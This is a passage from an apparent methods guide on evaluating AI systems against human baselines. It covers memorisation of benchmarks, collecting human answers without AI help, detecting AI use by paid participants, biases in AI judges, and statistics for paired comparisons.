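A date such as "2023 or earlier" is only an upper limit, set by when the dataset was published. An evaluator would have to ask the provider when the Bridge, Eedi or MTM sessions took place before treating them as pre-LLM. Dates that students or tutors mention in the MTM chats can't settle this, because Kizilcec and colleagues replaced personal details, including dates, with invented ones to protect privacy.

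For code review, SWE-bench Verified includes code changes but not reviewers' opinions of them. An evaluator can collect dated review comments from public code-hosting sites such as GitHub. Other records, such as those from schools and hospitals, usually come with agreements about who may see them. Sending these records to an AI company's servers could break those agreements, even if the evaluator is allowed to read them.

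### Memorisation and AI contamination

Old public records are free of AI work, but AI companies have had years to include them in training data. A model may therefore reproduce a human response from its training data, which is called *memorisation*. Recent records are less likely to be in the training data, but they may contain AI-written or AI-assisted work (*AI contamination*) unless the evaluator can filter it out.

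OpenAI found clear evidence that AI models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 public software projects. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with 15 turns to try different approaches. One AI judge rated how much each answer revealed about the task, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Every model reproduced the developers' original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. For a task that changed the rule for valid usernames, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new rule and the line numbers of the change from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI describes individual cases but gives no overall rate, so it's unclear how much of the benchmark each model had memorised.

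Memorisation makes an AI look more like the people in the records than it is. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled this setting from around Django 4.1. A model without that memory might have solved the problem differently from the developers.

Suppose D is how far the AI's responses would be from the recorded human ones, on average, without memorisation. If the model reproduces the human response exactly on a share m of the items, and those items are otherwise typical, the evaluator will measure

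measured departure = (1 − m) × D.

If D is 40 on some scale and the model has memorised a quarter of the items, the evaluator measures 30, which understates the departure but still shows it. A measured departure of 4 is much harder to interpret, because D could be 5 with 20% of the items memorised, or 40 with 90% memorised. Memorisation can therefore make a large departure look small, but it is unlikely to explain the large changes that Abdulhai and colleagues found when models revised the students' essays.

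The bias can go the other way if the model has memorised a different version from the one in the baseline. For example, if an evaluator compares an AI's code with a developer's first attempt, but the training data contained the final version, recalling that version would take the AI's code further from the baseline. General knowledge of how people do a job is different from memorisation, and the evaluator shouldn't try to remove it. A model that has learned from thousands of code reviews what reviewers tend to notice will use that knowledge on new code too.

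### Testing for memorisation and reducing it

A *completion probe* gives the model the beginning of a human response and asks it to continue. If the model produces details it could hardly have guessed, such as an unusual phrase, it has probably seen the response before. The test should use only text that is new in the response. A student's second draft repeats much of the first, and a medical note may repeat earlier notes, so a model given those earlier texts can copy the repeated passages without having memorised them. Running the same test on unpublished responses shows how often the model matches by chance. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might have reproduced the response if the prompt had been worded differently.

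Where several people responded to the same input, the evaluator can also check whether the AI's response is closer to the published one than other people's responses are. If it is, that is a warning sign but not proof, because an AI that gives very typical answers may be closer to each person's response than those responses are to each other.

The most reliable remedy is a private archive, such as a company's internal code reviews or a tutoring firm's chat logs, as long as nobody has published it or allowed an AI company to train on it. However, other researchers can't easily check the results. For data that has to go online, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that help AI developers find a dataset and exclude it from training. The request forms for ArgRewrite and the Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus may keep out web crawlers, but they can't stop someone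 from reposting the files.

Evaluators can also test for memorisation by changing the input slightly. If the AI's response then departs much further from the human response, the AI was probably relying on memory. The changes must leave the human response usable. For the student who thinks 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8, an evaluator could change the sum to 1/5 + 1/5 = 2/10. The mistake is the same, and the tutor's question about where the 8 came from still works with the 8 changed to 10. Paraphrasing a whole essay is riskier, because the student's revision keeps many of the original sentences and would no longer fit the new draft.

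Finally, an evaluator can compare items from before and after the date when a model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised the newer items in training, so a larger departure from people's responses on them suggests that memorisation reduced the departure on the older ones. AI contamination complicates this comparison, because people who used AI on the newer items will have given responses more like the model's. If the model departs clearly from people in both sets, neither problem is a good explanation, since both tend to shrink the departure. If the departure appears only in the older items, AI contamination may have shrunk it in the newer ones, or people may have changed how they work.

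### Age and selection

People's habits can change a lot even without AI. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, examined nearly 3 million notes from one American medical centre. The median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and the share of text identical to the patient's previous note rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. A 640-word note from an AI would be about 60% longer than the 2009 median but close to the 2018 median. It is best to use the latest years before AI use and to check whether the feature of interest was already changing. If it was, the evaluator can't assume that doctors today would, without AI, write as they did in the last of those years.

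The surviving records are also not a random sample of human work. The Pittsburgh writers were volunteers, mostly university students, and the Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus deliberately recruited learners whose English was fairly good. To make SWE-bench Verified, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500, removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. This makes scoring fairer but removes many cases in which a good developer would have asked what the description meant.

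The way researchers search an archive can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found students' mistakes for Bridge by searching for stock phrases that the platform's tutors use to point them out, such as "That is incorrect". Bridge therefore leaves out mistakes that the tutor overlooked. An evaluator can use it to compare an AI's reply to a known mistake with a tutor's, but not to test whether the AI would catch more mistakes than the tutor. That would require a random sample of all the students' answers, including those that the tutor accepted.

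## Collecting new human answers without AI help

Archives don't contain human responses to tasks that people have only recently begun to do, such as directing an AI coding agent. They are also inadequate when they omit something important that the person knew, as Bridge omits most of each tutoring session, or when a model has probably memorised the responses. In these cases the evaluator has to find people who will do the work now, without AI.

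Jaffe and Sherburn collected new human answers without AI help for TasteVal, their comparison of AI models with expert researchers. They wanted research problems with no solutions online, so they wrote eight from scratch, spending about 30 hours on each, on average. Before any expert saw a problem, a person tried to cheat at it and then to solve it. Jaffe and Sherburn have kept the problems private so that future models can't learn the answers in training.

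### Recruiting and preparing people

The evaluator should recruit people who match the reference human, even if others are easier to find. Ratings on recruitment websites are weak evidence of good work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) accepted only people with approval rates above 98%, but most participants on one of the two websites they used still seem to have used AI to answer. A better check is a short sample of the job, done under supervision and marked by someone experienced. The pass mark should reflect the reference human's level of skill, because keeping only the best applicants turns a baseline of typical practitioners into one of experts.

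The 24 TasteVal experts all had research experience directly related to their problem and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. While the experts had only a general summary of the problem, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. This preparation makes the comparison fairer, because an AI model has already been trained on a wide range of text. It also makes the baseline stronger than the work of someone who starts without preparation.

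People need practice with unfamiliar tools too. The TasteVal experts had to describe each experiment in writing to an AI coding system, and an automated monitor rejected unsuitable descriptions. The best human attempts averaged 5.6 rejections, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary detail, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Rejections used no computing time, so they probably did little harm. In a one-hour task, the same learning period could make people look much less able than they are, so it is worth giving them a practice item that doesn't count.

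### Setting the conditions

Both sides need the same limits on time and tools, and the limits shouldn't be so tight that they mainly test speed. In TasteVal, the median expert worked for 67 of the 120 hours allowed, and none reached the limit.

A ban on AI has to cover the work being compared, but it can allow AI for other tasks. In TasteVal, the experts could direct the shared coding model, Claude Opus 4.8, but had to design experiments and interpret the results themselves, because those were the skills being compared. For essay revision, the ban would cover chatbots and rewriting tools. The evaluator would also need a rule about grammar checkers and search engines that show an AI-written answer above the results.

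Jaffe and Sherburn don't describe any check that the experts obeyed the ban on AI. For short tasks, the evaluator can supervise people in person. For longer ones, saved drafts and a log of what people type and paste provide some evidence. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, because it invades privacy and people can still get around it. Participants have to be told about any monitoring and agree to it beforehand.

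Good human work is expensive. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay of $119 an hour, so 24 attempts cost about $219,000. Hourly pay avoids the incentive that a flat fee per item creates to finish quickly, perhaps with a chatbot. An evaluator can add a bonus for responses that score well in a *blinded rating*, in which judges don't know whether a person or an AI produced each response. A bonus also makes cheating more profitable, so it works best when someone watches the participants work.

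At least two people should respond to each input independently. An AI that leaves nine comments on a code change looks unusual beside a reviewer who leaves four, but less so if a second reviewer leaves eight. For a given budget, collecting one response per input gives the most precise estimate of the average difference between the AI and people, so an evaluator with little money can collect second responses for only a random subset of inputs.

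### Using all the attempts

Using the best human attempt as the baseline gives a model a higher final score to match, and in TasteVal it also affects how the researchers measure speed. They compare the computing time that a model and the experts need to reach the same score, using the fastest expert's time for each score. Suppose one expert reaches 50 points after 5 hours but never passes 70, while another reaches 50 after 15 hours and 100 after 40. The baseline then reaches 50 points in 5 hours and 100 in 40, which neither expert did. This combined baseline is a demanding test for a model but a poor estimate of what one researcher would have done.

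Reporting only the best score also hides the disagreement among experts, which was large in TasteVal. It is safer to keep every attempt and report the mean, the best score and the range.

Failed attempts also affect estimates of how long a task takes people. METR's time horizon for an AI model is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. For each task, METR averages only the times of the people who succeeded. If one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after ten, two hours is probably too low an estimate for the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.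 The estimated doubling time of the horizons was much more robust, changing by less than 10%.

### The shortage of people who work without AI

Even with a good procedure and generous pay, it is becoming hard to find people who will work without AI. METR had this problem when it repeated an experiment on software developers. In the first experiment, in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 39%). The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

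METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But Becker, Rush and colleagues (February 2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because more developers were declining to take part to avoid working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

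Of the developers who did take part, between 30 and 50% told METR that they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

An invented example shows how large this bias can be. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five of them take 9 hours each and the other five take 3, so AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer withholds four of the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment measures a fall from 60 hours to 48, a saving of only 20%. Because of this bias, METR thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up, although it can't tell from the data by how much.

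The same selection can distort a human baseline, but the direction is harder to predict. People who still agree to work without AI may have maintained their skills better than those who refuse, or they may be slower to adopt new tools. Unfinished tasks can also distort the baseline. One developer in METR's experiment completed none of the tasks that prohibited AI. If people mostly abandon the hard items, the remaining responses make unaided work look better than it is.

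Evaluators can reduce these problems by choosing the tasks themselves, asking people to agree to work without AI before they see the tasks, and reporting how many refused or dropped out. METR is considering fixed tasks, higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6. Recruitment is easier when nobody has to give up AI, but the pilot compares two AI models and so provides no baseline of unaided work.

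Even willing participants may not work as they would have if they had never used AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one trial, 354 people solved fraction problems, some with help from OpenAI's GPT-5. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more. People who had just lost the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 73% and skipped 11%. In a second trial, with 667 people and better controls for ability, the gap in solved problems was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

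Participants in these trials used AI for about ten minutes and then lost it unexpectedly, so the results can't show how a professional who has used AI for years would do after agreeing to a ban. They do suggest keeping AI out of the practice items. It is also worth asking people how often they normally use AI for the work in question and checking whether frequent users respond differently. Frequent users' work without AI is good evidence of what today's users would do if the tool broke down, but weaker evidence of how people worked before they had it.

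### AI use by paid participants

Some people agree to work without AI and use it anyway. Xu and Malkin looked for signs of this among 250 people who took a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recruited through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where researchers find paid participants. They flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

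Nobody knows how many of these people used AI. The method misses people who retype a chatbot's answer, and it can't distinguish answers a chatbot wrote from answers it only tidied for grammar. Estimates also depend on the method, as *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) points out in comparing automated classifiers, behavioural signs and self-reports. But no plausible error is large enough to explain the gap between the two websites, so it matters where researchers recruit.

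There is less evidence on prevention. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use AI, they flagged none of them, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked. That difference could easily be due to chance, but asking takes almost no effort. The request may also stop AI agents that fill in web forms for their users. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts and refused every time when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary survey in 21 of 30 attempts, but only seven when the survey included the request. Google's Gemini agent refused both versions.

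Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Some participants seem to have disabled the blocking code. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from paid online participants, 44 had seen AI-written ones. Of those 44, 63.6% treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. A minimum completion time will catch careless participants but may miss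 many who use a chatbot.

Unusual questions can help identify participants who used AI. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other participants. Such an answer is a good reason to look more closely at a response, though some people would give it without AI help.

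### Screening recent records

If new collection is too expensive, an evaluator may have to use recent records and remove the AI-written ones. The easiest first check is the account name, since automated accounts on code-hosting sites often have "bot" in their names. Declarations also help, such as a note that an AI tool co-wrote a code change. METR cites an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes about 4% of the code changes on GitHub. But these checks miss chatbot comments that a reviewer pastes under their own name without saying so.

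Patterns in the text reveal some of the remaining cases. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in ChatGPT, and deleted those words before submitting. Stray formatting symbols and near-identical answers from different people are other signs. Automated detectors, which estimate whether an AI wrote a text, can catch more, but they miss some AI-written text and flag some human writing.

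Suppose that 200 of 1,000 records are AI-written, and that a detector misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It removes 180 AI-written records and 8 human ones. Of the 812 that remain, 20 are AI-written, or about 2.5%. The result is much worse if the detector misses more, or if there was more AI-written work to begin with:

| AI-written records in 1,000 | Share the detector misses | Records left | AI-written share of those left |
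|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 812 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 60% | 912 | 13.2% |
| 800 | 10% | 278 | 28.8% |

If the AI-written records are indistinguishable from the responses of the AI under evaluation, they shrink the measured departure just as memorisation does. A true departure of 40 would appear as 39 if 2.5% of the records were AI-written, and as about 28 if 28.8% were.

Detectors can also exaggerate the difference between AI and human answers. The human answers they wrongly flag are likely to be the ones that read most like AI writing, perhaps because they are long and polished. If an evaluator removes those and then finds that the AI writes longer answers than people, the removal has partly caused that result. Account names, declarations and records of pasting are safer grounds for removal because they don't depend on the style of the answer.

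Lightly assisted work is harder to detect than work written entirely by AI. Velutharambath and colleagues note that detectors trained on text written entirely by people or entirely by AI do poorly on mixtures of the two, so a miss rate measured on wholly AI-written text is too low for lightly assisted answers. How much the missed answers matter depends on the comparison. A reviewer who has a chatbot polish a comment still chose which problem to raise, so the comment may be usable for comparing which problems people and AI systems notice, but not for comparing how they phrase them.

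## Measuring the difference and testing it

An evaluator can compare an AI's response with a person's response to the same input by measuring how much each changed the input, counting how often each made a certain kind of move, checking how many of the person's points the AI also raised, or having the same judges rate both. Each method gives a number for the difference, but interpreting it requires knowing how much people differ from one another and how easily the AI's answer changes for trivial reasons.

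### Size and direction of change

*Edit distance* is the fewest words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "the windy and slippery road" to "the icy road" takes two deletions and one replacement, so the distance is 3/5, or 0.6. Adding "not" to "society should popularise self-driving cars" gives a distance of only 1/6, or 0.17, although it reverses the meaning.

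Embedding models get closer to meaning. They convert a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e(x) is the list for the original draft, the person's revision h and the AI's revision a shift it by

s_H = e(h) − e(x) and s_A = e(a) − e(x).

The length of a shift, written ‖s‖, measures how far the revision moved from the draft. The cosine compares the two directions:

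cos(s_A, s_H) = (s_A · s_H) / (‖s_A‖ × ‖s_H‖).

The cosine between the two shifts is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with s_H = (2, 1) for the person and s_A = (6, −2) for the AI. The lengths are about 2.2 and 6.3, and the cosine is 10/14.1, or 0.71. The AI moved the text nearly three times as far as the person did, in a partly similar direction.

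An evaluator can also calculate the cosines between the AI's shifts on different essays. If these are much higher than the cosines between different people's shifts, the AI is pushing everyone's writing the same way. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for this pattern by plotting the shifts for all 86 Pittsburgh essays in two dimensions. Such a plot is easy to read but discards most of the embedding, so it is better to calculate lengths and cosines from the full embeddings. Abdulhai and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other embedding models, which is a sensible check because models differ in which texts they place close together.

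The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares how often two texts use each word. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)]

and the sum runs over every word k. Imagine a draft that consists only of the words "car" and "accident" in equal numbers, and a revision in which each makes up a quarter of the text and "innovation" makes up the other half. Then P = (0.5, 0.5, 0), Q = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and M = (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), which gives

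- KL(P‖M) = 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.375) = 0.415
- KL(Q‖M) = 2 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.375) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208
- JSD = (0.415 + 0.208)/2 = 0.31 bits.

With base-2 logarithms, the JSD runs from 0 for texts with identical word frequencies to 1 for texts with no words in common. Some software returns the square root, which here would be 0.56, so a report should state which version it uses. The JSD ignores word order. Short texts can have a high JSD by chance because each contains only a small sample of its writer's vocabulary.

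### Rates of coded moves

For a tutor's reply or a doctor's advice, the type of action often matters more than the wording. The evaluator defines the types, and two people then label every response independently without knowing who wrote it. Their raw agreement can mislead when one label is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

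If two coders each mark 60% of replies as questions, they will agree on 52% of them by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

Suppose a human tutor and an AI each reply to the same 100 student mistakes:

| | AI asks a question | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Human asks a question | 25 | 35 |
| Human does not | 10 | 30 |

The human asks a question 60% of the time and the AI 35%, a difference of 25 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 45 cases where they made different choices, because the other 55 don't show which of them asks more. The human alone asked in 35 of those 45 cases and the AI alone in 10, so the test statistic is (35 − 10)²/45 = 13.9. A value this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally inclined to ask (p is about 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 13 to 37 points.

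A trained classifier can replace the human coders when there are thousands of replies. In their study of maths tutoring, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun trained one on labelled classroom talk and used its estimated probability of each move instead of a yes or no, so that borderline cases didn't count as certain. They compared novices and seven models with expert tutors on eight features, which makes 64 comparisons. About three of these would be significant at the 5% level even if there were no real differences, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

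### Recall and precision against human points

Reviews and feedback consist of separate points, so the evaluator can match them. If a human reviewer makes five comments on a code change, the AI makes eight, and three of the AI's comments each raise a different one of the human's points, then

- *recall of human concerns* = matched human points / all human points = 3/5 = 60%
- precision = matched AI points / all AI points = 3/8 = 38%.

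Precision here measures agreement and not correctness, because human reviewers miss problems too.

These figures depend heavily on the matching rule, because line numbers alone don't show whether two comments concern the same problem. An AI can also raise its recall by commenting on everything. It helps to calculate the same figures for a second human reviewer. If the second reviewer makes four comments and two of them match the first reviewer's five, their recall is 40%. The AI's 60% is higher, but it made twice as many comments, so a fairer comparison would use only its four most important ones.

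Another check is to match the AI's comments against a human review of an unrelated code change. Generic advice such as "add more tests" will match that review too. If recall is still 20%, about a third of the original 60% may come from such advice.

### Rating both with the same judges

To compare quality, judges can give blinded ratings to the AI's work and the person's on the same scale, such as a general one from 1 to 5 or a specialised one like PDQI-9 for medical notes. Scoring only the AI's work would be a mistake, even if the human work has already passed an earlier review, as METR's March 2026 review of AI and human code changes, mentioned earlier, shows.

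METR studied how often project maintainers would merge (accept into the main code) AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. They were working without their usual automated checks, the issues were old, and some of the decisions were matters of taste. On average they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. So even work that had met the real standard failed about a third of the time under the study's conditions. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is

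34 / 68 = 50%.

METR counted any change that failed the tests as a rejection. After METR adjusted for strictness that also affected human work, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been about 35 points, and a reader would have wrongly attributed all of it to the models.

One weakness of the adjustment is that it assumes maintainers reject the same share of good AI changes as of good human ones. Another is that the 68% comes from only 47 changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55 to 81%, and the adjusted score of 50% could be from 42 to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

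The adjustment also does not correct for the unequal conditions METR warns about, in which the models had only one attempt. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to current models.

### When judges can guess the source

Hiding the source matters because labels change people's ratings. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged which texts were more faithful to a literary style. They chose the AI's text 47.8% of the time when the labels were accurate and 61.5% when the researchers swapped them.

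Removing the labels may not stop raters from recognising which answers came from an AI. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), raters gave an AI's answers about diabetes an average of 4.37 for quality and clinicians' answers 3.58, but the two sets differed markedly in length. A rater who noticed this could have guessed the source of many answers. Research reviewed in *"Is This Book AI-Generated?"* (2026) suggests that most readers detect AI text at close to chance, while people who use language models for writing every day can be highly accurate. METR's maintainers may also have recognised a change that their project had merged, or the style of AI code.

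Evaluators often ask judges to guess the source to check whether blinding worked, but the guesses also reflect quality. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who knew nothing about the source of some poems rated those they took to be human 0.89 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those they attributed to AI. Even the same poem was rated higher by readers who took it to be human, whoever had written it. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), clinicians attributed to AI 77.8% of the case descriptions it had written from a basic prompt, but only 14.7% of those it had written with a fuller method, which they also rated much higher. The rate of correct guesses can therefore be low because the AI's work was good or high because it was bad. It is best to collect the guesses after the ratings and ask for reasons, since "it used the same three headings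 every time" is better evidence of failed blinding than "it was dull".

### AI judges

Using a language model as the judge is cheap, but some models share preferences that people don't have. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge strongly favoured AI-written stories over human ones, while human raters did not, although neither was told the source. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges preferred text with markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) by 17 to 40 percentage points more than human readers did, though on only 30 pairs. AI judges also favoured longer summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where the longer one won about 74% of decided comparisons, but human judges tend to prefer longer summaries too, so this isn't purely an AI bias.

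The bias may be strongest when the AI's output differs most from a person's. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models choose between human and AI summaries of the same articles. They used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the AI summarisers for about 100. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if it was the same both times. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and nearly all of them preferred the AI summary more strongly when its wording overlapped less with the human one. Some AI summaries may really have been better, and larger judges may behave differently. But an evaluator who relies on such a judge could mistake a large difference from human work for an improvement.

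Choosing a judge from another company may not help, because *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models favour model-written text in general and detected no extra preference for their own.

A better remedy is to have people rate a random subset and use their ratings to correct the judge's estimate. Suppose an AI judge scores the AI's essays 0.8 points above the human ones across 500 pairs. On the 100 pairs that people also rated, the judge's gap is 0.7 and the human raters' gap is 0.1. The judge overstates the gap by 0.6 on those pairs, so the corrected estimate is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Its uncertainty has to include the error from both the 500 pairs and the 100-pair subset.

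### Human spread

The distance between an AI's response and a person's will usually be above zero, even if the AI behaves exactly like a randomly chosen competent person, because competent people also differ from each other. The evaluator therefore has to compare that distance with the distances between competent people's responses to the same input.

In this invented example, two people and an AI respond to each of eight inputs, and a measure of distance runs from 0 to 100.

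| Input | AI to person 1 | AI to person 2 | Mean AI-to-human | Human-to-human | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 38 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | 33 | 35 | −2 |
| 4 | 61 | 53 | 57 | 41 | 16 |
| 5 | 47 | 51 | 49 | 38 | 11 |
| 6 | 28 | 34 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| 7 | 66 | 58 | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| 8 | 39 | 45 | 42 | 32 | 10 |
| Average | 46 | 45 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 8 |

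Most of the 45.5-point difference between the AI and people is ordinary variation among people, which leaves an excess of 8 points. Input 4 deserves a closer look. Input 7 has the largest difference, but it is not especially suspicious because the two people were almost as far apart from each other.

With only person 1, the evaluator would have seen an average distance of 46 and had no way to know whether people typically differ by 10 points or by 45. The algebra is simplest for a numerical feature such as length. Let b be the difference between the AI's average and people's average on an input, and let σ_A² and σ_H² be the variances of AI and human responses. If the responses are independent, then on average

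(a − h)² = b² + σ_A² + σ_H²

(h₁ − h₂)² = 2σ_H².

One human response per input reveals only the first total, which could be large because the AI is different or because people vary.

Under these equations, the AI can be closer to people than they are to each other and still differ from them systematically. Suppose the length of people's answers has a standard deviation of 20 words, the AI's has one of 5, and the AI writes 10 words more on average. The AI-to-human figure is 100 + 25 + 400 = 525, while the human-to-human figure is 800. A second AI response to each input makes it possible to calculate the systematic difference. The AI-to-AI figure is 2 × 25 = 50, and subtracting half of each within-group figure from the AI-to-human figure leaves b² = 525 − 400 − 25 = 100.

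Anyone's scores will tend to be closer to a group's average than to another individual's. An AI can therefore be closer to the human average than people are to each other without being more typical than a person. *CLARA* (2026), which describes a dashboard that scores how well people collaborate, gives an example. On a 100-point scale, the AI's scores were 8.79 points from the human average, while individual people's scores were 10.25 points from each other. The AI was 14% closer, but if three or more raters vary in the same way, a new rater of the same kind would be at least 18% closer to their average than they are to each other.

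The measured difference also depends on which human variation it is scaled by. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales the difference between AI and human text by the variation between two consecutive passages of human writing. This works well for judging whether an AI can continue a text, but the variation between different writers is probably larger. The choice of human reference answers can also affect the results. In *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), replacing the reference answers with other approved human answers reversed the order of two models, although the main conclusions held.

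*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a method for deciding whether an AI can replace a human rater, which the evaluator can use when several people have responded to each input. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks, on each item, whether the AI or that person is closer to the remaining people. The closer one gets a success, and a tie counts as a success for both. The AI beats that person if its success rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the AI's lower cost, and it passes overall if it beats at least half of the people. The paper recommends at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The method also works for free text, given a measure of similarity, but it favors answers near the consensus and could pass an AI that never expresses a reasonable minority view.

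### The noise floor

An AI's answers can change for reasons unrelated to what the evaluator is studying. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. A small model changed 14.9% of its answers after the swap and 14.1% after a sentence was paraphrased, which altered about the same amount of text. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% isn't by itself evidence of gender bias. A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038).

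The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. In another test, changing 5% of the words altered about 6% of a model's answers to one question, and changing 60% altered about 14%. Running the same prompt repeatedly is a weaker check, because it measures only the randomness in the model's output. Yang and colleagues found 14 effects of gender or writing style that exceeded this randomness, but 12 of them disappeared when compared with the effects of paraphrasing.

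Those 14 effects came from a reanalysis of MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and style influence language models more than they influence human experts. With the paraphrase comparison, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The reanalysis used 100 cases, so it may have missed real effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the test too strict. The method can still detect subtle bias. When the researchers swapped the gender in biographies of professors and nurses, models became less inclined to identify women as professors, even though their final answers rarely changed.

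People have a noise floor too, since a doctor may answer a reworded question differently. To claim that an AI is more sensitive than people to a patient's gender, an evaluator should compare

(AI changes after the swap − AI changes after a paraphrase) − (human changes after the swap − human changes after a paraphrase).

### Paired and clustered data

Because the AI and the people respond to the same inputs, the evaluator should test the differences within each input. In the eight-input example, the excess averages 8 with a standard deviation of 5.4, so

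standard error = 5.4/√8 = 1.9.

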